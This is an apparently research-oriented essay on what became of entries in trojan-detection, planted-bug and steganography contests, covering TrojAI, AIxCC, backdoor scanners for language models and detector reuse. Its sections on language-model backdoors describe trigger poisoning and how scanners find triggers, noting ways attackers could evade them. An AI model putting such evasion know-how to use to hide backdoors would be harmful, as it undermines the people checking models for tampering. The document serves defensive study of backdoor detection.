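Cash is more likely to produce additional work when that work earns little academic credit and is expensive to do. Researchers can publish a new detection method, but they get much less credit for making it easy to install or testing it on models that other people built. Publications also don't cover their hardware costs. A funder with $100,000 should therefore put much of it into cloud credit and the conditions for reusable code, and rely on publication and public rankings to attract academics who already study trojans.

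An organizer can measure how much cloud credit increases entries if more teams apply for it than the budget can cover. The organizer can choose recipients by lottery from the credible applicants, then compare how many teams in each group submit a working detector. Suppose 12 of the 20 teams that receive credit submit one, compared with 5 of the 20 that don't. The credit then added about seven entries, with a standard error of three. A lottery can't measure the effect of the main prize, because every team competes for it.

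## What became of the entries in trojan detection contests

A prize that attracts extra work is still poor value if nobody can use the result. But a detector can be useful in some senses and not in others.

### Four levels of reuse

| Level | What somebody has to show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The code still runs | Someone other than the author can start the program and get an answer | Whether the answer is any good |
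| It works on new cases from the same organizer | A good score on models the author never saw | Whether the program relies on that organizer's habits |
| It works on another organizer's cases | A good score on models that other people built with their own code | Whether it works against someone who is trying to evade it |
| Somebody uses it in practice | A company or agency runs it on models it might deploy | Whether it ever finds anything |

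A detector can skip a level, since a company might adopt one that nobody has tested on outside models. If real trojans are rare, a detector that doesn't work could run for years before anyone noticed. Evidence of use is also the hardest to find. An organizer can check the first two levels with models it already has, but only users know which detectors they run.

TrojAI has good evidence on the first two levels. The evaluators reran many old containers, including on the weak trojans described earlier, and built a system for rerunning past submissions with different settings. The best detectors kept most of their performance on holdout models. Reese and colleagues found that, over the first nine rounds, the cross-entropy of the best single detector changed by 14% on average between the test and holdout sets.

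### TrojAI's detectors on the models of other rounds

To check for over-specialization, the evaluators ran the detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. This test falls between the second and third levels, because the organizer stayed the same but changed its recipe. The change wasn't drastic, since the models in every round classified synthetic traffic signs pasted onto road scenes.

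The table summarizes the evaluators' descriptions of three teams. "Slight" means that they saw a little transfer.

| Team | Round the detectors were built for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | August 2020 | good | slight | poor |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | December 2020 | good for several entries | good | poor |
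| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | February 2021 | good for some entries | fair for some entries | good |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | August 2020 | good | slight | slight |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | December 2020 | slight | fairly good | slight |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | February 2021 | poor | poor | good |
| ARM-UCSD | December 2020 | poor | good | poor |

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers broadened over time, and Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. But by February 2021 the team had had months to study the labelled models from August 2020 and could have trained its detectors on them. Good results on an old round show that a team kept what it had learned, but not that its detector can handle something new.

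A detector's results on later rounds indicate how well it might work on future models, and none of the seven such results in the table is good. TrinitySRITrojAI's detectors transferred slightly better than the others at first, but its February 2021 entries did poorly on both earlier rounds, so experience with more kinds of model didn't automatically make a team's detectors more general.

The failures may look worse than they were, because the evaluators used cross-entropy for this test, which penalizes badly scaled probabilities, and teams tuned that scale to particular rounds. In one later round, a team submitted a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy (0.147), although another of the team's entries ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 against 0.958. Two values chosen to suit one round could easily be wrong for the next.

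The successes may also look better than they were. Teams made many submissions, and the evaluators credit Perspecta-PurdueRutgers with transfer when some of its entries transferred. A user with no labelled models from the new source couldn't tell which entries to pick.

### What makes a detector fail

The evaluators also looked for the model settings that caused detectors to make mistakes. For each good detector in a round, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's settings whether the detector would classify that model correctly. They then measured how much each setting contributed to the prediction.

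Learning rate and the number of training passes mattered a lot, while familiar architectures and datasets often didn't. Detectors were also less accurate on models with few classes, and teams did badly on newer architectures. A detector that nobody maintains will therefore probably get worse as models change, even if attackers don't.

The amount of poisoned data can also matter. In the March 2024 round on network traffic, detectors were right 94% of the time when a model was trained with at least 15,000 poisoned examples, and 62% of the time when it was trained with fewer. The 62% comes from only 21 results, so the true value could be from about 41% to 83%.

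Some findings are based on even less data. In a reinforcement-learning round of September 2024, detectors were 88% accurate when a certain trigger pattern was absent and 29% accurate when it was present. The evaluators ran 17 detectors on 48 models, giving 816 results, but only 17 results involved the pattern. All 17 must therefore come from one model, which 12 of the 17 detectors got wrong. That is good evidence that different teams' detectors shared a blind spot, but we can learn little about the pattern from one model, which may have been unusual in other ways.

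Reese and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis used only around 300 of the about 900 million different models that the settings in the February 2021 image round allowed. An analysis this small can find large weaknesses, but it isn't enough to establish which models a detector is safe to use on.

### Moving to another kind of model

The evaluators could run the cross-round test only on image classifiers, because most detectors work on one kind of model. A program written for image classifiers usually can't run on a language model, so it fails at the first level. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work in one domain often fail in another, and that teams had to do significant work to change domains even when their general technique stayed about the same.

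The methods behind the entries have been reused more widely than the programs themselves. Trigger recovery was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's rounds, particularly as models grew. Weight analysis was faster but became much less effective on large, complex models. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier needed little change between domains, but it had to be trained on a new labelled batch each time.

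Large language models remained the hardest case. In the October 2024 round on language models trained to follow instructions, the detectors had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than answering 0.5 every time. Those entries would be of little use to somebody checking a chat model today, regardless of how the same teams did on traffic signs.

### Combining several teams' detectors

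A funder who keeps every entry can try combining several. The evaluators tested this without rerunning any detectors. They trained a second program to combine the probabilities that the better detectors had given for the test models, then checked it on the holdout models. One version used LASSO, a weighted sum that drops detectors that add little. The other used a support vector machine (SVM), which can fit more complicated patterns.

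The table gives their cross-entropy on the holdout models. Lower is better.

| Round | Task of the models | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
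| 7 | names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | three language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

LASSO beat the best single detector in five of nine rounds. In round 2 it was worse than answering 0.5 every time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the best single detector in the table was chosen using the holdout results. But LASSO still wins five rounds when the single detector is chosen by its test score, as a real user would have to do.

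The evaluators concluded that, for now, single detectors were more reliable than combinations. They suspect that the combinations overfit, partly because many of the detectors were similar. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds, so 17 detectors provided much less information than 17 independent ones would have.

A follow-up study had better results with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers also chose a few dissimilar detectors instead of using them all. In round 3, five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.149 on the holdout models, almost the same as all 17 (0.148). A forest that used only the best team's detectors had 0.233. In round 6, where LASSO and the SVM had both done worse than a single detector, four detectors from two teams had a cross-entropy of 0.218, compared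 with 0.280 for the best team alone.

This is a decent argument for requiring working code from the runners-up as well as the winner. But the evidence covers only two rounds, and the holdout models came from the same process as the models used to fit the forest. A user would also have to run four or five programs on every suspect model and would need a labelled batch to fit the combination.

### After the Trojan Detection Challenges and the SaTML contests

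Much less is known about what happened to the entries in contests that paid prizes. The organizers and winners of the 2022 and 2023 Trojan Detection Challenges and the 2024 SaTML trigger contest described the methods as they stood when the contests ended, so their accounts can't show whether anyone has maintained or used the code since.

The lack of public reports is not evidence that the entries were useless. A company that scans models with a winning detector has little reason to announce it, and attackers would then know what to evade. TrojAI's intended users included US intelligence agencies, which are even less likely to disclose their tools. Winners of the 2022 challenge had to give their code to the organizers but not necessarily to the public, so outsiders may not even be able to check whether it runs.

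The methods are easier to trace, but they can mislead about what a contest achieved. The leading entries in 2023 used tuned versions of GCG, which predates the contest, so any use of GCG today can't be credited to the contest. The relevant test would be whether the tuned versions work on models from other sources. The two leading entries in the SaTML trigger contest could be reused only if another organizer also released several models trained from the same starting point.

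One contest entry, a method called FEUD, does reappear in a later publication. TrojAI's evaluators entered it in the other SaTML contest of 2024, which used an image classifier with 16 trojans, and described it in the programme's final report two years later. FEUD first builds a picture that tends to set off the trojan. An AI model then describes the picture, and an image generator uses the description to redraw it in a more recognizable form.

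FEUD came second in the contest, which asked 100 people to pick the right trigger from eight options after looking at the pictures. An average of 45% picked correctly across the 12 disclosed trojans, with rates ranging from 92% for a clownfish patch to 3% for an apple. For the four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing. The evaluators had designed FEUD mainly for patches. The published results all come from one classifier, so they don't show that FEUD works on new cases.

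#### Released models last longer than detectors

The models that organizers release have a clearer history of reuse than the detectors. About two years after the 2022 challenge, Huster and colleagues tested their linear classifier on its labelled models. TrojAI's evaluators even used models that NIST had rejected, both for the study of weak trojans and for the experiment with linear probes. FEUD is also a partial example, because it needed the SaTML organizers' trojaned classifier and answer key.

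A detector loses its value when someone writes a better one, but a set of models with known answers is still useful for testing the new detector. Models are also expensive to make, and researchers can download them without getting someone else's software to run.

However, if ten research groups develop detectors on the same released models, all ten can learn the same organizer's habits, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The number of papers that use a contest's models therefore doesn't show that its winning detectors work elsewhere.

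### Two scanners from outside contests

In 2026, two groups working outside contests published methods for finding triggers in language models. Neither group compared its method with a winning entry from the Trojan Detection Challenges or the SaTML contests, so the methods can be compared with contest work only indirectly. Both studies did test something related to that work.

#### Making a model repeat its poisoned training data

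Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that starts from the observation that models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces whole training examples, including the trigger.
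2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things: how little the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, how predictable the output becomes, and how far it departs from the usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed hostile phrase, and five of six that responded by writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

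The scanner needs no labelled batch, no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger, so it suits someone who has downloaded a single model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it also needs no knowledge of the trojan's behaviour, but that is true only of the search. The final step uses one scoring rule for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so a trojan that did something else would need its own rule.

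There is little evidence that the scanner works on other people's trojans. The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, using two triggers. The other two models came from Hugging Face, and the scanner caught both, but they had the same kind of fixed-phrase trojan as the researchers' own models. The paper also leaves open whether the scanner would find triggers that vary with context, or trojans in models that an attacker has trained to ignore near misses. Near misses help the scanner because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the trojan.

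For comparison, they ran BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the trojan's output. BAIT appears to come from Purdue researchers who took part in TrojAI. If so, this is the closest thing to an outside test of a method linked to TrojAI, although BAIT may not be the program the team submitted.

| Model family | BAIT's detection rate | Microsoft scanner's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.43 | 0.67 |
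| Phi-4-mini | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that BAIT did worse than its developers had claimed. Still, finding most of the trojans in two model families that other people had poisoned is a respectable result at the third level. The gap between the two scanners is hard to judge because their results may not cover exactly the same models. The study lists 6, 12 and 12 models in the three families, but BAIT's rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. The researchers had also designed their own scanner around the kind of trojan they used in the test.

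#### Trying every word

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumes a defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data, clean copy of the model or information about the trigger. Every configuration also has a sham model, trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

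Hughes and colleagues found that three search methods guided by gradients, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. The searches found generic strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a trojan. Entrants in the 2023 challenge also failed to find the planted triggers, but the study isn't a test of the winning entries because the tasks differed. The researchers had GCG search for inputs that make a model begin with "Sure, here is", whereas contest entrants knew the exact target strings and could start from sample triggers.

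A much simpler method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

They conclude that this look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but a defender couldn't count on the same success. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training, whereas a defender wouldn't know the trigger or its position. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and a two-token trigger would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

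Some of the first-place rankings also mean very little. In one Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger hardly stood out. In another, which was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduce such false leads by also measuring how strongly a candidate weakens the link between the input and the weights responsible for the safe behaviour. This removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, they give the cut-off as 0.70 in the method description and use 0.80 in the results, so it's unclear whether they fixed it in advance.

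#### Controls for trigger searches

Newer work on finding triggers has begun to include tougher controls. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines a model's early layers to score every token in its vocabulary. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The researchers had also trained the model on harmless decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording, and they counted picking a decoy as a failure.

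*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests another method against a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but without the backdoor. In three of five cases, the method ranked the trigger first for the backdoored model. It also ranked the trigger high for the control in those cases, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to recognize the phrase, not that the phrase sets off a trojan.

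## What became of the entries in contests on software bugs and hidden messages

Before the first trojan contests, organizers ran contests in which they planted bugs in programs or hid messages in images. Researchers have since tried some of the resulting tools on naturally occurring bugs.

### LAVA's bugs and the tools that learned their pattern

A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Comparing two fuzzers fairly requires knowing how many bugs a program contains, and for ordinary software nobody does. LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), which appeared in 2016, gets around this by inserting the bugs itself. *EvilCoder* (2020), which presents a rival method, describes how it works:

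1. LAVA runs a program and traces where each byte of the input goes.
2. It looks for bytes that the program rarely changes and no longer needs.
3. It adds a memory error to the program, with a check that lets the error happen only if those bytes equal a "magic" value.
4. It produces an input containing that value, which proves that the bug works.

LAVA-M, the best-known set of LAVA bugs, is spread across four small Unix programs. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) counts 28, 44, 57 and 2,265 bugs in them, so one program has 95% of the total. A specific four-byte value at a certain place in the input triggers each bug. Because there are about 4.3 billion possible values, a fuzzer that alters inputs at random will almost never hit the right one. In an early test, existing tools found 2% of LAVA's bugs, according to New Electronics' *Researchers find as few as 2%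 of software bugs are detected*.

The magic value that triggers each LAVA-M bug is written in the program, so a tool can note which constants the program compares its input with and try those instead of guessing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that relatively simple techniques could by then find effectively all the LAVA-M bugs, because the bugs follow a simple pattern. In *SAVIOR* (2019), five tools all triggered many of the bugs and differed mainly in speed. SAVIOR, the tool that the paper introduces, could also check each bug's condition directly, because LAVA-M puts every one inside a function called lava_get, a label that real bugs don't have.

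These techniques have some use elsewhere. Real programs also compare input with constants, for instance to recognize a file format, and a fuzzer that gets past such checks can test more of the program. But the rise from 2% to nearly 100% mostly shows that tools could now pass one kind of check. The bugs were nearly all alike, though they looked like a demanding test because they were hard to hit by chance.

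### New bugs every month

Rode0day, a recurring contest, began in May 2018 and released new programs every month. Fasano, who helped launch it, reports that in the first year the organizers inserted thousands of bugs into more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finding tools.

Fresh programs in each round stopped entrants from overfitting a tool to bugs they had already seen. They did much less to reveal whether a tool was over-specialized to the pattern the inserted bugs shared, because Rode0day's method of inserting bugs grew out of LAVA. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes the Rode0day and LAVA bugs as structurally similar.

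An extended version of LAVA made the pattern harder to exploit. A bug can depend on three separate input values that must satisfy a formula containing a random constant, so copying one constant is no longer enough. The extended version can also put bugs in places that no known input has reached. LAVA doesn't supply a triggering input for these, and some may be impossible to trigger, so a tool that misses one hasn't necessarily failed. An organizer who plants such bugs should leave them out of the score until somebody has triggered them.

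*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes the extended version and reports the most useful comparison with real bugs. The researchers ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs from Rode0day and LAVA-M, using more than 80 years of processor time. Those programs also contained 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them. If each real bug had independently had a 6% chance of being found, the fuzzers would have found at least one 95% of the time.

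In the study, the real and planted bugs were in very different parts of the programs, which may explain why every fuzzer scored zero on the real ones. The real bugs may also have been unusually hard to find, since these were established programs and people had probably fixed the easy bugs years earlier. Because all the fuzzers scored zero on real bugs, the study can't show whether the fuzzers that do better on planted bugs also do better on real ones.

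### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, planted bugs in a different way for its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025. Experts wrote most of them by hand, modelled them on past vulnerabilities and put them into real open-source software. Each entrant built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. Entrants could not touch their systems once the contest started.

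| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | About 40 | 7 |
| Prizes | $2 million for each of seven teams | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |
| Software projects | 5 | 24 in the scored challenges |
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real vulnerabilities announced at the time | 1 | 18 |

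The figures for the semifinal come mainly from DARPA (2024), and those for the final from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number to 63. The percentages rose steeply from the semifinal to the final, but the software and the rules also changed, so the systems may not have improved that much.

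The prizes in the table add up to $22.5 million. DARPA had put the contest's total prize money at $29.5 million, while Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives $30.5 million.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the contest's own records. It lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. An input that proved a vulnerability existed earned up to 2 points, and a working patch earned up to 6, because a patch saves a developer more work. Slow answers earned as little as half. A multiplier also penalized inaccurate submissions. A team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost 6% of its points there, and a team with 40% accuracy lost 13%, which fits the formula

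multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. This lets teams take some risks but punishes flooding. It cost the team Theori 16.3 points and second place.

#### Real vulnerabilities alongside the planted ones

Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted vulnerability. The organizers included them only so that the systems could look for real ones. DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities after the final, Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste gives 27. The differences may come from checks that continued after the contest, but none of the three accounts reconciles the numbers.

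All three counts are far better than zero out of 50, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities the AIxCC software contained, so the share that the systems missed is unknown. The AIxCC systems also had language models, which the fuzzers in the earlier study didn't. Still, the AIxCC result shows that systems built for a contest with planted defects can also find real ones.

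Real findings need more checking, because no answer key covers them. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, where Woeste works, brought in a security company to reproduce each finding before telling the software's maintainers. Some findings turned out not to matter. Apache POI's maintainers, for example, warn users to expect any kind of exception when the software processes a document, so they don't count an exception as a security problem.

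#### What decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running. One challenge used the network-analysis program Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring around then, probably because they ran out of disk space. The last-placed system ran out of memory and never recovered. Several of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, but they don't credit the win mainly to their team's methods, which makes their explanation easier to believe.

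The researchers also tried ordinary techniques on the planted vulnerabilities. Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and two simple AI patching agents correctly fixed 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The laboratory conditions were easier than the contest's, since the patching agents received a working proof of each vulnerability and didn't have to handle dozens of challenges at once. Six of the seven contest systems also found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing missed. Still, a funder couldn't have identified the best detection method from the scoreboard.

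#### Patches that pass every automatic check

The answer key could show whether a system had found a planted vulnerability, but not whether its patch was right. Among patches that passed every automatic check, experts found that 38% from one simple agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Some of these stopped the crash without repairing the cause, and others changed what the program did. The more accurate contest systems still got 16% to 21% wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a later review of 630 AI-written patches that found 20% to 40% wrong.

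*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that AIxCC's organizers checked patches by hand after the contest. A prize that relied on automatic checks alone would pay for many bad patches. Scores for removing trojans have the same weakness.

### Released code that nobody else could run

To accept prize money and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release its system under an approved open-source licence. All seven finalists released their systems, four of them on the day DARPA announced the winners. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, the organizers also offered finalists support for turning their systems into products.

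Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code more than half a year later and found the systems largely unusable outside their original teams. They give three reasons:

- The contest's cloud was gone. Team Atlanta's system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud and 42 terabytes of storage, and it called the cloud's own software to start more machines as it ran.
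- Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software, such as the part that tracks spending on language models. Seven groups would therefore have to update seven versions whenever a provider changed something.
- The systems were all of a piece. Somebody who wanted one team's fuzzer and another team's patching agent would have to rebuild one inside the other.

"Largely unusable" is a little strong. The researchers' own survey shows that three teams had published versions that run on one machine, and a fourth had published a guide to running its system that way. The other three systems, including the winner, had neither. The researchers also had a reason to stress the problem, since their paper presents a solution to it.

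#### What it took to adapt the winner

OSS-CRS is a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. It supplies the parts these systems share, including limits on processor time, memory and language-model spending. It also accepts any project in the format used by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Chin and colleagues moved three bug-finding parts of ATLANTIS to OSS-CRS. The Java part took about one person-day, the multi-language part about three, and the C part more than four. They replaced the calls to the contest's scoring system and rewrote how each part builds the software it tests, but left the main search methods almost unchanged. They also dropped some secondary components, one of which had contributed only 1.7% of ATLANTIS's results in the contest.

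About eight person-days is little effort compared with a $4 million prize. But the group doing this work included members of Team Atlanta, so it knew the system well. Someone new to the system would probably need longer. The researchers have so far tested their framework on only one of the seven finalists.

They then ran the adapted parts on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, using a single 32-core machine and spending at most $50 per project on language models. They found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed one, and had yet to respond about the other six. It's hard to know how many of the bugs could have been found without ATLANTIS, since there was no plain fuzzer running on the same projects for comparison.

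#### Who uses the systems now

Mostly the teams that built them. Chin (2026), in conference slides on *OSS-CRS*, describes the seven released systems as largely unmaintained, with two active, three showing no activity and two archived. The active work has produced a good deal, as Woeste's figures show:

| Team | Vulnerabilities found since the contest | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 of them fixed |
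| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 related to the Linux kernel, 10 in other software | ? |

Maintainers' confirmations are good evidence that the tools work on software that contest organizers have not modified, but weaker evidence that the tools are easy for others to use. None of these figures shows how many maintainers run a finalist's system themselves.

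In 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, took in both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, giving them a home outside their original teams. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) lists OSS-CRS as a "sandbox" project. OSS-CRS also now has a benchmark made partly from AIxCC's challenges, so the planted cases are being reused.

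It's also getting harder to tell how much the contest contributed, because language models improved quickly after the final and the adapted systems can switch to newer ones by changing a setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that maintainers now receive more valid AI-generated findings than they can handle. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. AIxCC's decision to pay more for patches looks better now than it did in 2025, since correct patches reduce that backlog and tools that only find bugs add to it.

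#### Paying for adoption afterwards

DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million for teams that integrated their systems into real software. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that teams had to show they had deployed the technology in critical infrastructure projects. Paying for deployment is the right approach, but the sum is only about 6% of the $22.5 million awarded for performance in the two stages.

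Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track with limited resources, because small development teams need something that runs cheaply on one machine. If the organizers had held back part of the prize until an outside laboratory had installed the system, as suggested earlier for trojan detectors, the laboratory would have found ATLANTIS's problem while Team Atlanta still had a reason to fix it.

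### Hidden messages and unfamiliar cameras

Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. In the 2010 contest BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), entrants had to identify which images contained a message. The embedding algorithm, HUGO, was public, so entrants could hide messages in their own pictures and train a detector on as many examples as they liked. They still had difficulty because some test images came from a different source than the training images.

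Hiding a message slightly changes the fine noise in a picture, but that noise also depends on the camera and on any later processing. Suppose a detector measures noise on a scale where clean pictures from camera A average 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a message adds 1. For camera A, a threshold of 10.5 catches 84% of the messages and wrongly flags 16% of the clean pictures. If clean pictures from camera B average 11 with the same spread, that threshold wrongly flags 84% of them. The detector's ROC-AUC is 0.92 on pictures from either camera alone, but about 0.84 on an equal mix of the two. These numbers are invented, but the problem is common and is called cover-source mismatch.

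The later ALASKA contests used pictures from many more cameras and processed them in many different ways, so an entrant could no longer do well by learning what one collection of clean images looked like.

In a trojan contest, the clean models can vary too, so publishing the insertion method doesn't protect entrants from surprises. But the ALASKA remedy would take much longer, because a camera produces another clean image in a fraction of a second, while a simple image classifier of the kind TrojAI used takes hours to train.

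### Depending on the organizer's defects or on their computers

The tools that did well on LAVA-M ran on anyone's computer but were fitted to one organizer's pattern for planting bugs. ATLANTIS's methods found real bugs, but the system couldn't start without the contest's cloud.

Dependence on the organizer's computers is much easier to notice and repair than dependence on the organizer's defects. A program that needs those computers fails to start elsewhere, and a programmer can work out why, whereas a detector that depends on the defects still runs and reports its answers with high confidence. An organizer who can check for only one should check for dependence on the defects, because users will discover the other problem themselves.

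Trojan detectors fully share the LAVA problem. A hundred trojans from one script are like 2,394 bugs with one kind of trigger, and new models from that script are like another month of Rode0day. Trojan detectors should be less affected by the AIxCC problem, because TrojAI's containers already work offline and each one is far easier to move than a system spread over 20 machines. This could change if entrants start building detectors around commercial AI models, which need a connection and which their makers eventually withdraw.

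Contests on software bugs differ from contests on trojans in what teams can do afterward. Ordinary software is full of real bugs, so the AIxCC teams could take their systems to new projects and find some within days. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the input that triggers it. Known trojans planted by real attackers are scarce, and an input that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anybody tampered with it.

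Most bugs are accidents, but an attacker who plants a trojan or hides a message wants to avoid detection and can study the detector first. A detector's success against real bugs is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against such an attacker. In this respect, steganography is closer to planting trojans than software bugs are.

A trojan contest could still borrow AIxCC's idea of including cases with nothing planted. After the deadline, the organizer could run the leading detectors on a few hundred models that strangers have uploaded to a public site. The results couldn't count toward the prize because there would be no answer key. But if a detector flagged half of the models, users would know not to rely on it, since it's very unlikely that half of all public models contain trojans.
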